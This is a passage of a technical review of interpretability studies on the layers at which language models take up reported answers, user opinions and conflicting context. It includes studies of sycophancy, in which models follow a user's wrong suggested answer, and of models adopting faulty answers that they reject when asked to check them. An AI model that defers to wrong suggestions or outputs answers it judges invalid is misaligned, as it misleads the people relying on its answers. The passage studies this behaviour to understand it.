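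Another possibility is that the early layers pass on something other than the number, such as the fact that a calculator has proposed an answer at this point in the prompt. Patching 117 over 137 could not detect this, because both prompts contain a calculator's proposal, but knockout would remove it along with the number. Both experiments could then be right, with general information about the proposal leaving the source position early and the specific value leaving it after layer 17.

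### How this compares with the numbers in the question

Models seem to stop using the numbers in a sum at an earlier layer than they stop using a reported answer. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, replaced one token's vector at a time in Llama-3.1-8B with an uninformative average. In their basic arithmetic example, every token mattered until about the middle of the network and hardly at all after that. By contrast, overwriting the reported value at layer 23, 72% of the way up, still removes two thirds of its effect.

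They also skipped single layers of Llama-3.1-70B at earlier tokens only, and measured how the computation at later tokens changed. Skipping a layer in the second half changed very little, except for a few layers at the very top. This is compatible with a late handoff, since a later position can still read the source position at layer 23, but the information it reads there was probably written in the first half of the network.

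In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) give a more precise figure for the layers at which the numbers in a question reach the answer position. They looked for the smallest part of Llama-3-8B that can still do short sums such as 42 + 20 − 15 without writing out any steps. In the lower layers, they replaced each token's vector with its average over many prompts containing the same token, so that it carried no information about the other numbers. Above those layers, they let only the last token receive information from the other tokens, and only for a few layers.

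Llama-3-8B could do without attention between tokens in its first 15 layers, and attention in the next two (layers 15 and 16, counting from zero) was then enough. On sums of three numbers, this reduced model reproduced 99.5% of the full model's correct answers. The same reduction worked equally well on these sums in Llama-3.1-8B. The full Llama-3-8B also uses this route, since blocking the last token's attention to the others in layer 15 alone greatly reduced its performance on every task.

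They also applied the logit lens, and the correct answer became visible around layer 24. Combined with the patching results, this gives a rough timeline for 32-layer Llama models. The numbers in the question reach the answer position about halfway up, the model's own answer becomes readable about three quarters of the way up, and a reported answer takes over shortly afterwards. If the timeline holds within a single prompt, the report has its main effect on the answer position once the model has more or less worked out its own answer, with only about seven layers left to compare the two.

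That is still a conjecture, because the prompts in *All for One* contain no reported answer. The route is also specific to plain sums. On simple word problems about cookies, the reduced model reproduced at most 2% of the full model's correct answers.

### The same shift in questions about facts

Influence can move from a source position to the final token even when the prompt contains no outside advice. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes a patching test on OLMo-2-13B with sentences such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "linguist". Patching is effective at the word "linguist" in early layers and at the final token in late layers.

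Zahedi and colleagues located the change more exactly in Gemma-3-4B-it. In a prompt asking for the capital of Russia, they replaced the vector at "Russia" with the vector at "Japan" from a matching prompt. The model answered "Tokyo" when they replaced it at layer 21 or below, and "Moscow" from layer 22 upwards. For the Dallas question, they copied vectors from the same question about Oakland. Copying at the city's position changed the answer only up to layer 24, while copying at the last position changed it only from layer 25 upwards.

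The J-lens finds *Texas* early at the word "Dallas" but ranks it first only from layer 28, when changing the vector at that position no longer affects the answer. In a test with antonyms, the J-lens didn't show the word "comfortable" at its own position until layer 23, after the later tokens had already received the information they used from that position. An edit based on that reading failed at every layer.

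A lens might likewise decode 137 from the vector at the source position in layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, even though that vector no longer has much influence on the margin.

The model has to turn Texas into Austin, and the earlier editing results showed that it does so from the information at the city's position. The calculator's 137, however, is already in the form of an answer, so the model can copy it to the answer position. This difference might be why the shift comes a little later for reported values, although the table below compares different models and criteria.

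| What the model reads | Model | Layer of the shift | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in a sum | Llama-3-8B | 15–16 of 32 | about 50% |
| A country, to give its capital | Gemma-3-4B-it | 22 of 34 | 65% |
| A city, to give its state's capital | Gemma-3-4B-it | 25 of 34 | 74% |
| A reported wrong value | Llama-3.1-8B | 25.25 of 32 | 79% |
| A reported wrong value | Qwen3-8B | 29 of 36 | 81% |

The Gemma figures show the layer at which the printed answer stops changing, while the last two rows show where two average curves cross. Zahedi and colleagues also kept only questions that the model answered correctly, and used one prompt format per task. So a difference of five or ten percentage points between rows may not be meaningful.

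The depth also depends on what the patch compares. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports an experiment that copies states between a base model and its fine-tuned version while both read the same text. From layer 14 onward, copying the states at the text's positions had no effect, and the difference between the versions lay in the positions after the text. This shift comes much earlier than in arithmetic. But the patch compares two versions of a model rather than two values in a prompt, so it doesn't show when a model has finished reading the text.

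### Other models and other tasks

Kawada and Kellis report that in seven models, the layers that read the value lie between 62% and 88% of the model's depth. That range is Llama's window of layers 20 to 28, divided by its 32 layers. Rescaling is necessary because using layers 20 to 28 unchanged in Qwen3-8B shifts the log-probability in the wrong direction.

To compare models, they take the difference that a report makes to the characteristic error's log-probability and measure how much of it a knockout of the band removes. Their main text gives a range of 39 to 71% for the seven models. The appendix is more cautious:

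- Only five models have a difference above 0.30 nats, the minimum that they had set in advance. In Gemma-4-E4B the report adds 0.019 nats and in Qwen3-14B it adds 0.162, which leaves too little for a knockout to remove.
- Of the five estimates, three are clearly above zero. The other two rest on about 60 problems each and have wider intervals.
- In Qwen3-8B, the knockout removes 3.41 times as much as the report had added.

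Qwen3-8B must be one of the five models. Its knockout causes a loss of 2.66 nats, so the report must have added about 0.8, well above the minimum. But 3.41 is far outside the range of 0.39 to 0.71, so the range can describe at most four of the models.

If a knockout lowers the answer's log-probability by more than the report raised it, the knockout has also disrupted something else. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025), which applies the method to a different type of network, warns that blocking attention is an unnatural intervention and doesn't reveal what information passes through a connection. Llama shows a milder form of the problem. Blocking the value in all of its layers lowers the log-probability to −3.55, below the −2.90 that the model gives with no report, so Kawada and Kellis exclude that result from their estimate of uptake. The ratio for Qwen3-8B should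 be excluded for the same reason.

The random control doesn't solve this, because a randomly chosen token of the question is probably less important to the model than a number it is about to copy. In Qwen3-8B, blocking random tokens caused a loss of only 0.09 nats, compared with 2.66 nats for blocking the value. The difference shows that the value's position matters, but not that the whole 2.66-nat loss comes from the normal route. Patching gives better evidence for Qwen3-8B. It cuts no connections, and its curve puts the handoff at nearly the same fractional depth as in Llama.

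The result is much weaker on systems of linear equations, where the reported answer is a list such as [0, 3, 8] and takes up thirteen tokens. Blocking attention to the original report removes, on average, only 2.5% of the report's effect in Llama and 24% in Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-8B, this knockout destroys the effect on 48% of the problems and does little on the rest, and it is twice as strong for two equations as for three.

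Kawada and Kellis's explanation is that the model copies the list through a long stretch of text, so later copies can replace the original. This is plausible, and it would also explain why the knockout has less effect on longer lists. Blocking the copies as well as the original would test this explanation. Until then, the linear systems show that the source position is not always the position of the first mention, but they add little evidence that models integrate reported answers late on tasks other than arithmetic.

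### From margins to answers

Overwriting the answer position in Llama reverses the margin, making the correct answer more probable than the candidate, on only 19% of the 108 problems, whichever layer one chooses. On the problems where this happens, the median layer is 30.5, near the top. The rate is low in large part because Llama already prefers its characteristic error to the correct answer. Even when the prompt reports the control value, the mean margin is +2.09, so a perfect replacement would still leave the average problem with a positive margin. The 84% drop at layer 31 is a better measure of how much of the report's effect has reached the answer position.

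More seriously, the margin is a poor guide to what the model answers. Kawada and Kellis report that its correlation with adoption is 0.12 in absolute value for problems they chose to cover the whole range, 0.30 for the 108 Llama problems, and 0.56 for 60 Qwen3-8B problems. Squaring these correlations shows that the margin accounts for about 1%, 9% and 31% of the variation in adoption.

The candidate's mean margin over the correct answer is 10.65 nats when Llama adopts the characteristic error and 8.22 nats when it rejects it. At 8.22 nats, the candidate is still about 3,700 times as probable as the correct answer, so in most of those rejections the model is probably giving a third answer, which the margin doesn't include. This also explains why the candidate's own probability predicts adoption much better than its margin does.

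In Qwen3-8B, the position that the researchers scored was not the first token of the number, where the model starts its answer, in 53% of cases. Qwen models split numbers into single digits, as Mamidanna and colleagues note, so 127 and 137 both begin with the token 1. To compare them, the researchers have to supply the 1 and look at the next digit.

Kawada and Kellis selected the 108 and the 60 problems for disagreement in the model's behaviour. This is a sensible way to find cases where a patch has something to change, but it probably also enlarges both the effects and the correlations. There is less reason to think it changes the depth of the crossing, and the knockout results held up on new problems. The evidence for the depth is therefore stronger than the evidence for any claim about how often the late layers decide the printed answer.

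### Four steps or one gradual change

Kawada and Kellis describe the process in four steps. The model admits the value as a candidate for the current problem, promotes it above its rivals, transports its influence away from the source position, and integrates it into the answer position. They have layer-by-layer evidence for the last three steps, but not for admission. They infer admission from the fact that Llama adopts a number much less often when the prompt attributes it to an unrelated problem. This shows that the model's answer depends on how the prompt describes the number, but it doesn't show at which layer the description has its effect.

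They timed only some of the steps, and those overlap. They describe transport as occupying layers 20 to 28. The logit lens shows the characteristic error's largest advantage over the control at layers 26 to 28, slightly after the handoff at 25.25, although promotion is supposed to come before transport. Integration at the answer position is under way by layer 23 and still incomplete at layer 31.

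Promotion at the answer position could hardly come before transport. The prompts differ only in the reported number, so the vectors at the answer position can differ only through what attention has brought there. If 137 rises in rank at that position because the prompt reported it, attention has already carried some of its influence there. The rise measured by the lens is therefore better understood as a result of transport than as a separate, earlier step. The data fit a single gradual change at the answer position, from roughly layer 20 to the top, at least as well as they fit two separate steps.

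Admission may still come first, because the early layers seem to pass on something about the report before the specific value leaves its position. An obvious candidate is the information that the number is a proposed answer to this problem. The same patching method could test this with two prompts that contain the same number but attribute it to either the current problem or a different one. If overwriting the source position with the vector from the different-problem prompt stopped having an effect well before layer 17, admission would happen at an earlier depth than the transfer of the value.

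## Whether other kinds of context take effect at the same depth

Kawada and Kellis placed the handoff about 80% of the way up the network, but they tested only two models, on sums. Other researchers have tested opinions, false statements, misleading examples and contradictions within a model's own memory. Most also place the effect in late layers, although some of their methods were very unlikely to produce any other result.

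### Where the competing answers separate

The logit lens offers the easiest comparison, since it shows where the suggested answer pulls away from the one the model would otherwise give.

Wang and colleagues applied the lens to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects. The user adds a line such as "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a wrong answer. Seven models from different families chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, the lens shows no clear preference in the first ten layers. The runs with and without the opinion separate around layers 16 to 19 of 32, and the user's answer dominates from about layer 19 (59% of the way up). In Qwen2.5-7B, the preference shifts at layer 22 of 28 (79%).

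Their curves suggest that when the prompt contains the opinion, the right answer fails to gain ground in the layers where it normally would. This differs slightly from their description of opinion overriding learned knowledge, because Llama never builds up a strong preference for the right answer that later layers could reverse.

In sums, too, Llama's own answer became readable shortly before the reported number took over, at about layers 24 and 25. Outside evidence may therefore take effect at different layers in the two tasks, but roughly when the model's own answer forms in both. This is a guess based on separate experiments. The model may also need fewer layers to answer a multiple-choice question, because the answer is a single letter that the prompt already contains.

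The exact figure of 59% deserves some caution because Wang and colleagues rescale the four options' scores at each layer, setting the lowest to 0 and the highest to 1. A lead of 0.01 then looks as large as a lead of 10, so it is hard to tell when a preference becomes strong enough to matter.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) ran the broadest survey of this kind in *Memory vs. Context?*, testing 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral 3 families. A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. They compared the log-probabilities of the first tokens of the stored capital and the false one at every layer, on 500 prompts per condition. In all the families, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. The lens's weakness in lower layers could explain part of this late separation.

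Late separation also doesn't determine which answer the model prefers. Qwen3-14B never preferred the stored capital when the prompt used a question-and-answer format, but preferred it 95% of the time when a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" replaced the question. Inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's use of the false capital from 29% to 93%. The same kind of insertion lowered Qwen3-4B's use of the false capital by 28 percentage points.

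Models show late separation even when the prompt proposes no answer. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) further trained four models on short biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of the people had a second biography that contradicted the first about their university or employer. A comparison version of each model was trained on only one biography per person. Both versions then completed sentences about facts such as where a person had studied.

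In GPT2-XL, certainty rose at the same rate in both versions until layer 40 of 48 (83% of the model's depth). After that, it kept rising in the comparison version but fell in the conflicted version as probability moved to the second university. The other three models followed a similar pattern. Late separation is therefore not limited to external evidence, and may occur whenever a model has two answers available and must produce one.

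### Patches that favour the top of the network

Two of these three teams also patched. Wang and colleagues patched the layer where the runs with and without the opinion differed most, which they report as layer 32 in Llama and layer 27 in Qwen. Copying Llama's state from the run without the opinion into the run with it reduced agreement with the user by 36%. Copying the other way raised agreement to 47%.

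However, layer 32 is Llama's last layer. The vector there goes straight to the unembedding matrix, so replacing it makes the model give the other run's answer, whichever layer determined that answer. The 47% is consistent with this, since Llama agrees about that often when a user actually states an opinion (46 to 49% in versions where the user also mentions a level of expertise). The Qwen patch leaves at most one layer to run. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues put Llama's greatest divergence around layer 23, and a patch there would have been much more informative.

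Pham and colleagues tested many layers, so they could have found the strongest effect at a different depth. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time, at the last token of the prompt, with a state from a run that produced the competing answer. The most effective layers were 43 of 48 in GPT2-XL, 14 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B, 28 of 32 in OPT-2.7B and 33 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, or 88 to 92% of the way through the model. Replacing the output of the best layer changed the answer in 63 to 73% of cases in three of the models, but in only 24% in GPT2-XL.

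Pham and colleagues patched only the last token, which still favours the upper layers, the only ones where such patches worked in the Dallas experiment. They therefore located the end of the process but learned little about what happens at the person's name. They also left out the MLPs, which other researchers have linked to the recall of facts.

The effect was weaker for real facts. The team repeated the training with DynamicQA, a dataset of real-world facts that includes changing and disputed ones. Copying states from the comparison version of the model at the best single layer changed the answer in 14 to 43% of cases, compared with 21 to 67% for invented people. The late layers matter in both settings, but a single layer has less control over the answer when the training data contains many other traces of the fact.

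### Early effects in a sentiment task

The main counterexample is Hatua's *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (2025), a study of how context changes the sentiment of a sentence. It uses the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers numbered 0 to 11. The 8,000 sentence pairs include simple negation ("nice" and "not nice"), sarcasm, and changes of setting, such as "haunting" applied to a horror film or a romantic comedy. Hatua patched one layer at a time and measured the change in the output of a probe that classifies sentiment from the final layer.

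No kind of context peaked in the middle layers, which Hatua expected to matter most. Simple negation and sarcasm peaked at layer 11. Comparisons, double negation and the film-genre examples peaked at layers 0 to 2, in the bottom quarter of the network. If these results are right, a small model can adjust a word's meaning to its context within its first few layers.

The counts are unreliable, though. The paper refers to fifteen kinds of context but describes fourteen, and it lists one of them, conditional sentences, under both early and late peaks. It also reports that the three strongest layers are 9 to 11 for thirteen kinds, which is impossible if six or seven kinds peak at layers 0 to 2. The abstract concludes that integration happens mainly in late layers, which fits the report of thirteen kinds better than the early peaks.

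The method may also favour layer 11 and the lowest layers, because a patch at layer 11 changes the vector that the probe reads and a patch in the lowest layers replaces something close to the words. The early peaks might therefore show where the changed words enter the computation, much as patching the number 137 at its own position works best in lower layers. They don't rule out a late effect at the answer position, and patching each position separately would show whether both occur.

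### What happens before the answers separate

In some tasks, the model must combine parts of the prompt before it can have a candidate answer. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave models several worked examples with a question mark in place of the arithmetic operator. Examples such as 8 ? 6 = 14 and 3 ? 5 = 8 suggest addition, but a single one, 7 ? 2 = 5, suggests subtraction. The model has to work out 6 ? 3.

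One misleading example, even among eight, can greatly reduce accuracy. Across the arithmetic task and one with invented words, accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58. When the example made Qwen3-4B switch from a right answer to a wrong one on the arithmetic task, 81% of the wrong answers used the misleading operator, compared with the 50% expected from a random choice between the two wrong operators.

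Linear probes detected both operators at around layers 5 to 20, in models with 28 to 36 layers. The logit lens gave neither operator much probability until the late layers. Jiao and colleagues infer that the conflict arises in lower layers and that upper layers resolve it. The probe evidence is weaker than it appears, because they trained each probe to detect whether any of the examples used a particular operator. A successful probe shows that the model encodes the operator in the odd example, but the model may not yet be using that operator as a possible answer.

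There is more direct evidence that a state below the top layers can control whether a model uses its context. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a layer's vector as a combination of a few directions, called *features*, chosen from a very large set. The paper's autoencoders have about 131,000 features per layer.

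One experiment steered models by strengthening a handful of features at the last token of the prompt. It used questions where a passage gave one answer but the model still gave the answer it had memorised. In Gemma-2-9B, strengthening eight features made the model give the passage's answer in 79% of cases on one dataset and 76% on another, compared with less than 3% without steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures with steering were 51% and 59%. On questions without a conflict, the steered Gemma model still answered correctly at least 95% of the time.

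The strongest feature in Gemma was at layer 28 of 42. Similar features with strong effects appeared in neighbouring layers, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that the pattern mainly forms and operates in layers 26 to 29 (62 to 69% of the model's depth). Strengthening the layer 28 feature made most attention heads in a later layer attend more to the answer in the passage. A feature at layer 24 had little effect on attention in the next layer, but it activated the stronger features in later layers, which then increased attention to the answer.

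This suggests that the model may first enter a state that favours reading from the passage, and that attention in later layers then transfers the answer. That state could be the "admission" step that Kawada and Kellis could not place at any layer. But Zhang and colleagues pushed the features well beyond their ordinary strength, so the experiment shows what these features can do when activated artificially, and gives less evidence of how often they determine whether the model uses the passage without intervention.

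Steering is also a poor way to find the earliest relevant layer. Adding the main feature's direction at earlier layers worked about as well as adding it at layer 28, presumably because the addition stays in the residual stream. Successful steering at layer 20 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model normally forms the state there.

### Attention heads for context and for memory

Each attention layer contains several *heads*, which read from earlier positions in parallel and can specialise in different information. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick reported in 2023 that some heads promote the capital city the model has memorised and others promote the one stated in the prompt. If these roles were fixed, researchers could list the heads in each group, measure their depth and reduce one group's output to change the answer.

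Attention heads do not seem to have fixed roles. Fouilhé and colleagues discuss a 2025 study by Li, Chen and Tong in which "context heads" and "memory heads" switched roles after slight changes in the degree of conflict. Li, Chen and Tong also found that the combined effect of several interventions does not always equal the sum of their separate effects. A map of heads from one set of prompts may therefore be wrong for another, even in the same model.

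Pham and colleagues looked for a fixed set of heads in their own data. For each model, they took the heads that were among the top contributors in at least half of the conflicts, which gave 5 to 27 heads. Patching these heads changed the answer in 5 to 52% of cases for invented people and 3 to 29% for real facts. When they chose 30 heads separately for each question, patching changed the answer in 68 to 98% of cases for invented people and 35 to 61% for real facts. The comparison isn't quite fair because the fixed sets were smaller, especially in GPT2-XL, but it suggests that which heads matter depends largely on which facts are competing.

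In Qwen3-4B, Jiao and colleagues ranked attention heads by how much one misleading example reduced their support for the correct operator. The highest-ranked heads were mostly in late layers, with two prominent ones at layers 30 and 31 of 36. Ten of the top twenty were also in the top twenty for the task with invented words. A different group of heads, mainly in early and middle layers, attended heavily to particular examples and changed its output when those examples changed. This group overlapped less between the two tasks, with only four of its top twenty heads in common.

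Disabling five to ten heads from either group usually improved accuracy on prompts with a misleading example, while disabling random heads reduced it. The largest gains for the operator task were modest:

| Model | Early and middle heads disabled | Late heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.1% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 2.0% |

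These are relative gains, and each is the best of three settings, so they probably overstate the method's benefit slightly. In both Llama models, disabling the earlier heads helped more, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the late layers alone determine which of the two operators is used.

The selection method probably makes the second group of heads look later than it is. Jiao and colleagues scored those heads by their direct contribution to the output, using the unembedding matrix, so a lower head that works by changing what later heads do scores low. They rejected activation patching, arguing that a clean patch to an early head removes the conflict before the later heads have to resolve it. That is a reasonable objection if the aim is to study the resolving step in isolation, but an early patch that removes the conflict is useful evidence of where the outcome is determined.

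### When the model reasons before answering

When a model writes out its reasoning, its preference can also change from one forward pass to the next. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked this in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*. They prompted these ordinary instruction-following models to think step by step, so the results may not carry over to models trained specifically for long reasoning.

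Some questions were factual and others were matters of opinion, such as moral dilemmas. The prompt suggested a different answer from the one the model gave without a suggestion. The researchers split the model's written reasoning into ten equal parts. After each part, they added the words "Therefore, the best answer is" and used a tuned lens to compare the model's original answer with the suggested one at every layer.

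Before any reasoning, the models showed the usual pattern of little preference in the lower layers and a clear one in the upper layers. When the prompt included a suggested answer, the final layer already favoured it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning weakened this preference before the model had written anything. As the model reasoned, the preference grew in some cases and faded or reversed in others.

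Feng and colleagues conclude that the model's answer is not fixed once it has read the prompt, but part of this result follows necessarily from how they grouped the cases. One group contains questions where the model followed the suggestion when answering directly but not after reasoning, so the group's average curve will tend to start near the suggestion and must end away from it. The average curves also can't show whether preferences on individual questions drifted gradually or jumped at different points. Because the team read the model's internal states without editing them, a change in preference might either drive the written argument or result from it.

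The final answers also show that later passes can undo an early lean. Among the cases that Feng and colleagues classified, Qwen2.5-7B followed a user's suggestion on factual questions 423 times when answering directly. After reasoning, it returned to its original answer in 332 of those cases. In 26 others, it adopted the suggestion only after reasoning. But on factual questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had originally answered correctly, it followed the user's wrong suggestion more often after reasoning (17%) than when answering directly (8%).

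Some of the apparent improvement also comes from models switching to a third answer. In Llama, answers that matched neither the original nor the suggestion rose from 4% without reasoning to 31% with it. Feng and colleagues see this as a sign of more independent thinking, but these answers can still be wrong.

### How the depths compare

The studies used different models, and "the layer where it happens" means something different in almost every row below.

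| Kind of context | Model | What the researchers located | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's opinion | Llama-3.1-8B | Lens preference turns | 59% |
| A user's opinion | Qwen2.5-7B | Lens preference turns | 79% |
| A false statement against a stored fact | 31 models | Lens separates the answers | Above 50% |
| A passage against a stored fact | Gemma-2-9B | Feature that promotes use of the passage | 62–69% |
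| Conflicting examples | Qwen3-4B | Two heads that lose support for the right operator | 83–86% |
| Two stored facts | GPT2-XL | Lens shows certainty diverging | 83% |
| Two stored facts | Four models | Most effective patch at the last token | 88–92% |
| Context that changes sentiment | GPT-2 small | Most effective patch | Bottom quarter or last layer |

For user opinions, false statements and competing stored facts, the answer position shows a clear preference only in the second half of the network. This is the most general result, but it is not very surprising, because the answer position has to collect information from other tokens before it can favour an answer, and the lens can miss preferences in lower layers. A clear preference would therefore probably appear late even if the lower layers had mostly determined the answer.

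What the layers below that point do varies more with the task. The model can copy a reported number, but it has to infer an operator from several examples. Early and middle layers therefore probably matter more in some tasks than in others, and the results from disabling heads support this for conflicting examples.

The differences within the second half are less certain. In Llama-3.1-8B, a user's opinion takes effect at 59% of the model's depth when measured with the lens, while the handoff of a reported number occurs at 79% when measured by patching. Some of this gap comes from the choice of criterion, because the handoff marks a midpoint and the answer position had already begun to matter by layer 23, or 72%.

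Applying the same patch to both kinds of context would settle this. A researcher could give Llama two prompts in which the user favours different wrong options, then copy the states from one prompt into the other at the option letter and at the answer position. If the curves for the two positions crossed near layer 25, the gap between 59% and 79% would have come mostly from the methods. If they crossed near layer 19, Llama would be integrating an opinion at an earlier layer than a reported number.

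## Why a model can reject an answer and still give it

A reported answer takes over late in the network, so the model has few layers left in which to compare it with anything, and a comparison would help only if its result changed the answer. Kawada and Kellis therefore asked models to judge proposed answers in one conversation and to use them in another. Models often adopted answers they had rejected. Differences between the two tasks explain only part of this gap.

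### From a verdict to an answer

Being able to check an answer, representing the result internally, stating it and acting on it are four different things. A model might detect that a calculator's answer of 137 is wrong, and even write that it is wrong, without becoming any less likely to answer 137. Kawada and Kellis use *recruitment* to mean the causal effect of a model's own check of a candidate answer on whether it adopts that answer.

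They express the verdict as log-odds,

V = ln [P(valid) / P(invalid)]

using the probabilities that the model gives when it judges the candidate on its own. If it gives 137 a 10% chance of being right, V is ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.2 nats. The *recruitment gain*, ρ, is the change in the evidence's push towards the candidate for each nat of change in V, with the problem, the source and the candidate held fixed. The check then contributes

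ρ × V

to the push. With a gain of 1, a verdict of −2.2 lowers the margin of 137 by 2.2 nats. With a gain of 0.5 it lowers the margin by 1.1 nats, and with a gain of 0 it changes nothing.

The product is also zero when V is zero, so if a check has no effect on the answer, the model may have produced a verdict without using it, or it may never have produced one while answering. Most of the disagreement about these experiments is about which of the two happened.

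Nobody can directly set a model's verdict and leave everything else unchanged, so Kawada and Kellis approximate this by comparing candidates that pass a check that takes little compute with candidates that fail it. They also steer the model along an internal direction that separates the two groups.

### The last digit as a cheap check

A *certificate* is a test that every correct answer passes and that takes less computation than finding the answer. Checking the last digit of a sum or product is such a test, because that digit depends only on the last digits of the numbers involved. The correct answer to 4 × 28 + 15 is 127, so the test rules out 138 but not 137. If the last digits of wrong answers were random, one in ten would pass.

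A model that adopts 137 more often than 138 may be checking the last digit, or it may just be more tolerant of round errors such as 10, 30 or 90. Exact division can distinguish these explanations because the last digits of the two numbers don't determine the last digit of the answer. For example, 12 ÷ 6 is 2, but 42 ÷ 6 is 7. Tolerance of round errors should make a model favour wrong answers with the correct last digit equally in multiplication and division, while a last-digit check should do so only in multiplication. Kawada and Kellis found that all nine arithmetic models favoured these answers more strongly in multiplication.

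The last digit of a reported answer affects whether the models adopt it, but this effect may not come from checking the report. Before seeing any report, the models give wrong answers that keep the correct last digit more support than those that change it, by 3.65 to 6.47 nats. A model could therefore favor 137 because 137 had more support even before the report.

When candidates have equal prior support, the preference for those that keep the last digit disappears in Llama-3.1-8B but remains in both Gemma models. Keeping the last digit multiplies the odds of adoption by about 2.6 in Gemma-4-E4B and 4.1 in Gemma-4-31B. Kawada and Kellis prove that, under standard assumptions about the noise, noise in the support score can only push these estimates upwards. The absence of an effect in Llama is therefore fairly secure, but the Gemma figures may be inflated. The effect may also come from checking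 whether a candidate is odd or even, since every candidate in the main comparison that changes the last digit differs from the answer by an odd amount.

They also measured V itself in arithmetic by asking each model for a one-word verdict and reading the verdict's probabilities. In Qwen3-32B and the two 70B Llamas, these probabilities rank the correct answer above a wrong one 88 to 93% of the time. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and the two smallest Qwens, the rate is only 56 to 59%, and guessing would give 50%.

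Gemma-4-E4B responds to the last digit when it answers, although its one-word verdicts are barely better than guessing. The 70B Llamas give much better verdicts but respond only slightly to the last digit when support is equal. A model's verdicts can therefore be a poor guide to which distinctions affect its answers.

Among candidates with equal support, the push towards a candidate does rise with V. When a user supplies the number, the increase is 0.23 to 0.57 nats per nat of V in all nine models. Taken at face value, this means that every model uses roughly a quarter to a half of its verdict. But V may also reflect prior support that the noisy support score misses, in which case part of the relation would exist even if the model did no checking.

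### Assignments that break the rules

In arithmetic, fully checking an answer takes about as much work as calculating it. Kawada and Kellis therefore used *3-SAT*, a logic puzzle in which checking is much easier than solving. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "not x2, or not x4, or x8", and a solution sets each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. In one of their examples, a solver proposes setting x1 to x4 to true and x5 to x8 to false. A reader can go down the list of sixteen clauses and confirm that this breaks two of them, including the one above.

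The largest formulas have 14 variables and 84 clauses. Each of the twelve models received 236,820 prompts with a proposed assignment that broke at least one clause, and adopted it in 93 to 100% of them. Most formulas have several solutions, so a model that rejected the proposal could have given another, but the models almost never did. Ministral-14B gave another solution most often, in 779 trials, and the two 70B Llamas never did.

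In separate conversations, the models judged 2,287 of these faulty assignments twice, once with a one-word reply and once with room to write out their working. The table shows a selection of the models.

| Model | Rejects with one word | Rejects after working | Adopts what it rejected after working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 73% | 96% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 97% | 97% | 100% |
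| Gemma-4-31B | 73% | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Ministral-3B | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Ministral-14B | 0% | 100% | 93% |

The most extreme case was Qwen3-32B, which rejected every faulty assignment when it had room to work through them but adopted every one in the other task. Kawada and Kellis conclude that the models can judge the assignments competently but do not use that judgment.

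### Whether the verdict exists when the model answers

The two tasks differ both in their question and in how much working they allow. The checking prompt tells the model to go through every clause and lets it write up to 4,096 tokens. The answering prompt asks only for the assignment, without explanation or working. When the proposal comes from a tool, the question also tells the model to use the tool, so adopting the result is close to following instructions.

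The instruction to use the tool is probably not the main cause. Ministral-3B adopts 99.8% of faulty assignments from a tool and 99.0% from a user, even though the user prompt lacks that instruction. The ban on writing out intermediate steps is a more serious problem. Without written conclusions to refer back to, the model has to test dozens of clauses in the few passes before it gives an assignment.

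The one-word verdicts suggest that most of the models can't tell valid assignments from invalid ones when they reply at once. Ministral-3B rejects nearly every assignment, valid or invalid, and Llama-3.1-8B accepts almost all of them. Ten of the twelve models are at chance when their success rates on valid and invalid assignments are averaged. If these models have no useful verdict when they reply at once, V is close to zero in the answering task too, and the experiment can't show whether they would have used one.

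The verdicts with working are also hard to interpret because, as Kawada and Kellis acknowledge, that checker saw only faulty assignments. A model that always replied "invalid" would have scored 100%. If a checker misjudged each of the 84 clauses 5% of the time, it would wrongly reject about 99% of valid assignments. It would also reject nearly all the faulty ones, so it would score very well in the table.

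Kawada and Kellis partly answer this by noting that models can judge individual clauses. On that test, eleven of the twelve models score between 0.67 and 1.00, where guessing gives 0.50. The models therefore have the ability the full check requires, but judging one clause is much easier than judging every clause and combining the results before producing the first token of the answer.

Gemma-4-31B is a better example because its one-word verdicts are more accurate than chance, yet it still adopts 97% of the assignments it rejects. But those verdicts are weak evidence. The published averages imply that the model rejects about 72% of faulty assignments and 35% of valid ones, so a rejection only doubles the odds that an assignment is faulty. If the model gave its verdict full weight, the odds of adoption would halve, which would lower adoption from 97% to about 94%. A difference that small is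 easy to miss when adoption is so close to 100%.

The 3-SAT results show that these models give faulty answers that they could have caught by working through the clauses. The results are weaker evidence that the models had already represented those answers as wrong and that this had no effect on their output. A linear probe could test this by looking for the violated clause in the model's vectors during the answering task.

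### Physics, DNA and family trees

Kawada and Kellis repeated the comparison on scientific problems with exact answers. In one, two bodies with a heat capacity of 100 joules per degree start at 164 °C and 165 °C, and the model has to give the heat each absorbs. The answer is +50 and −50 joules. A proposal of +37.5 and −37.5 passes the simple check that the heats add up to zero, but it would leave the bodies at different temperatures.

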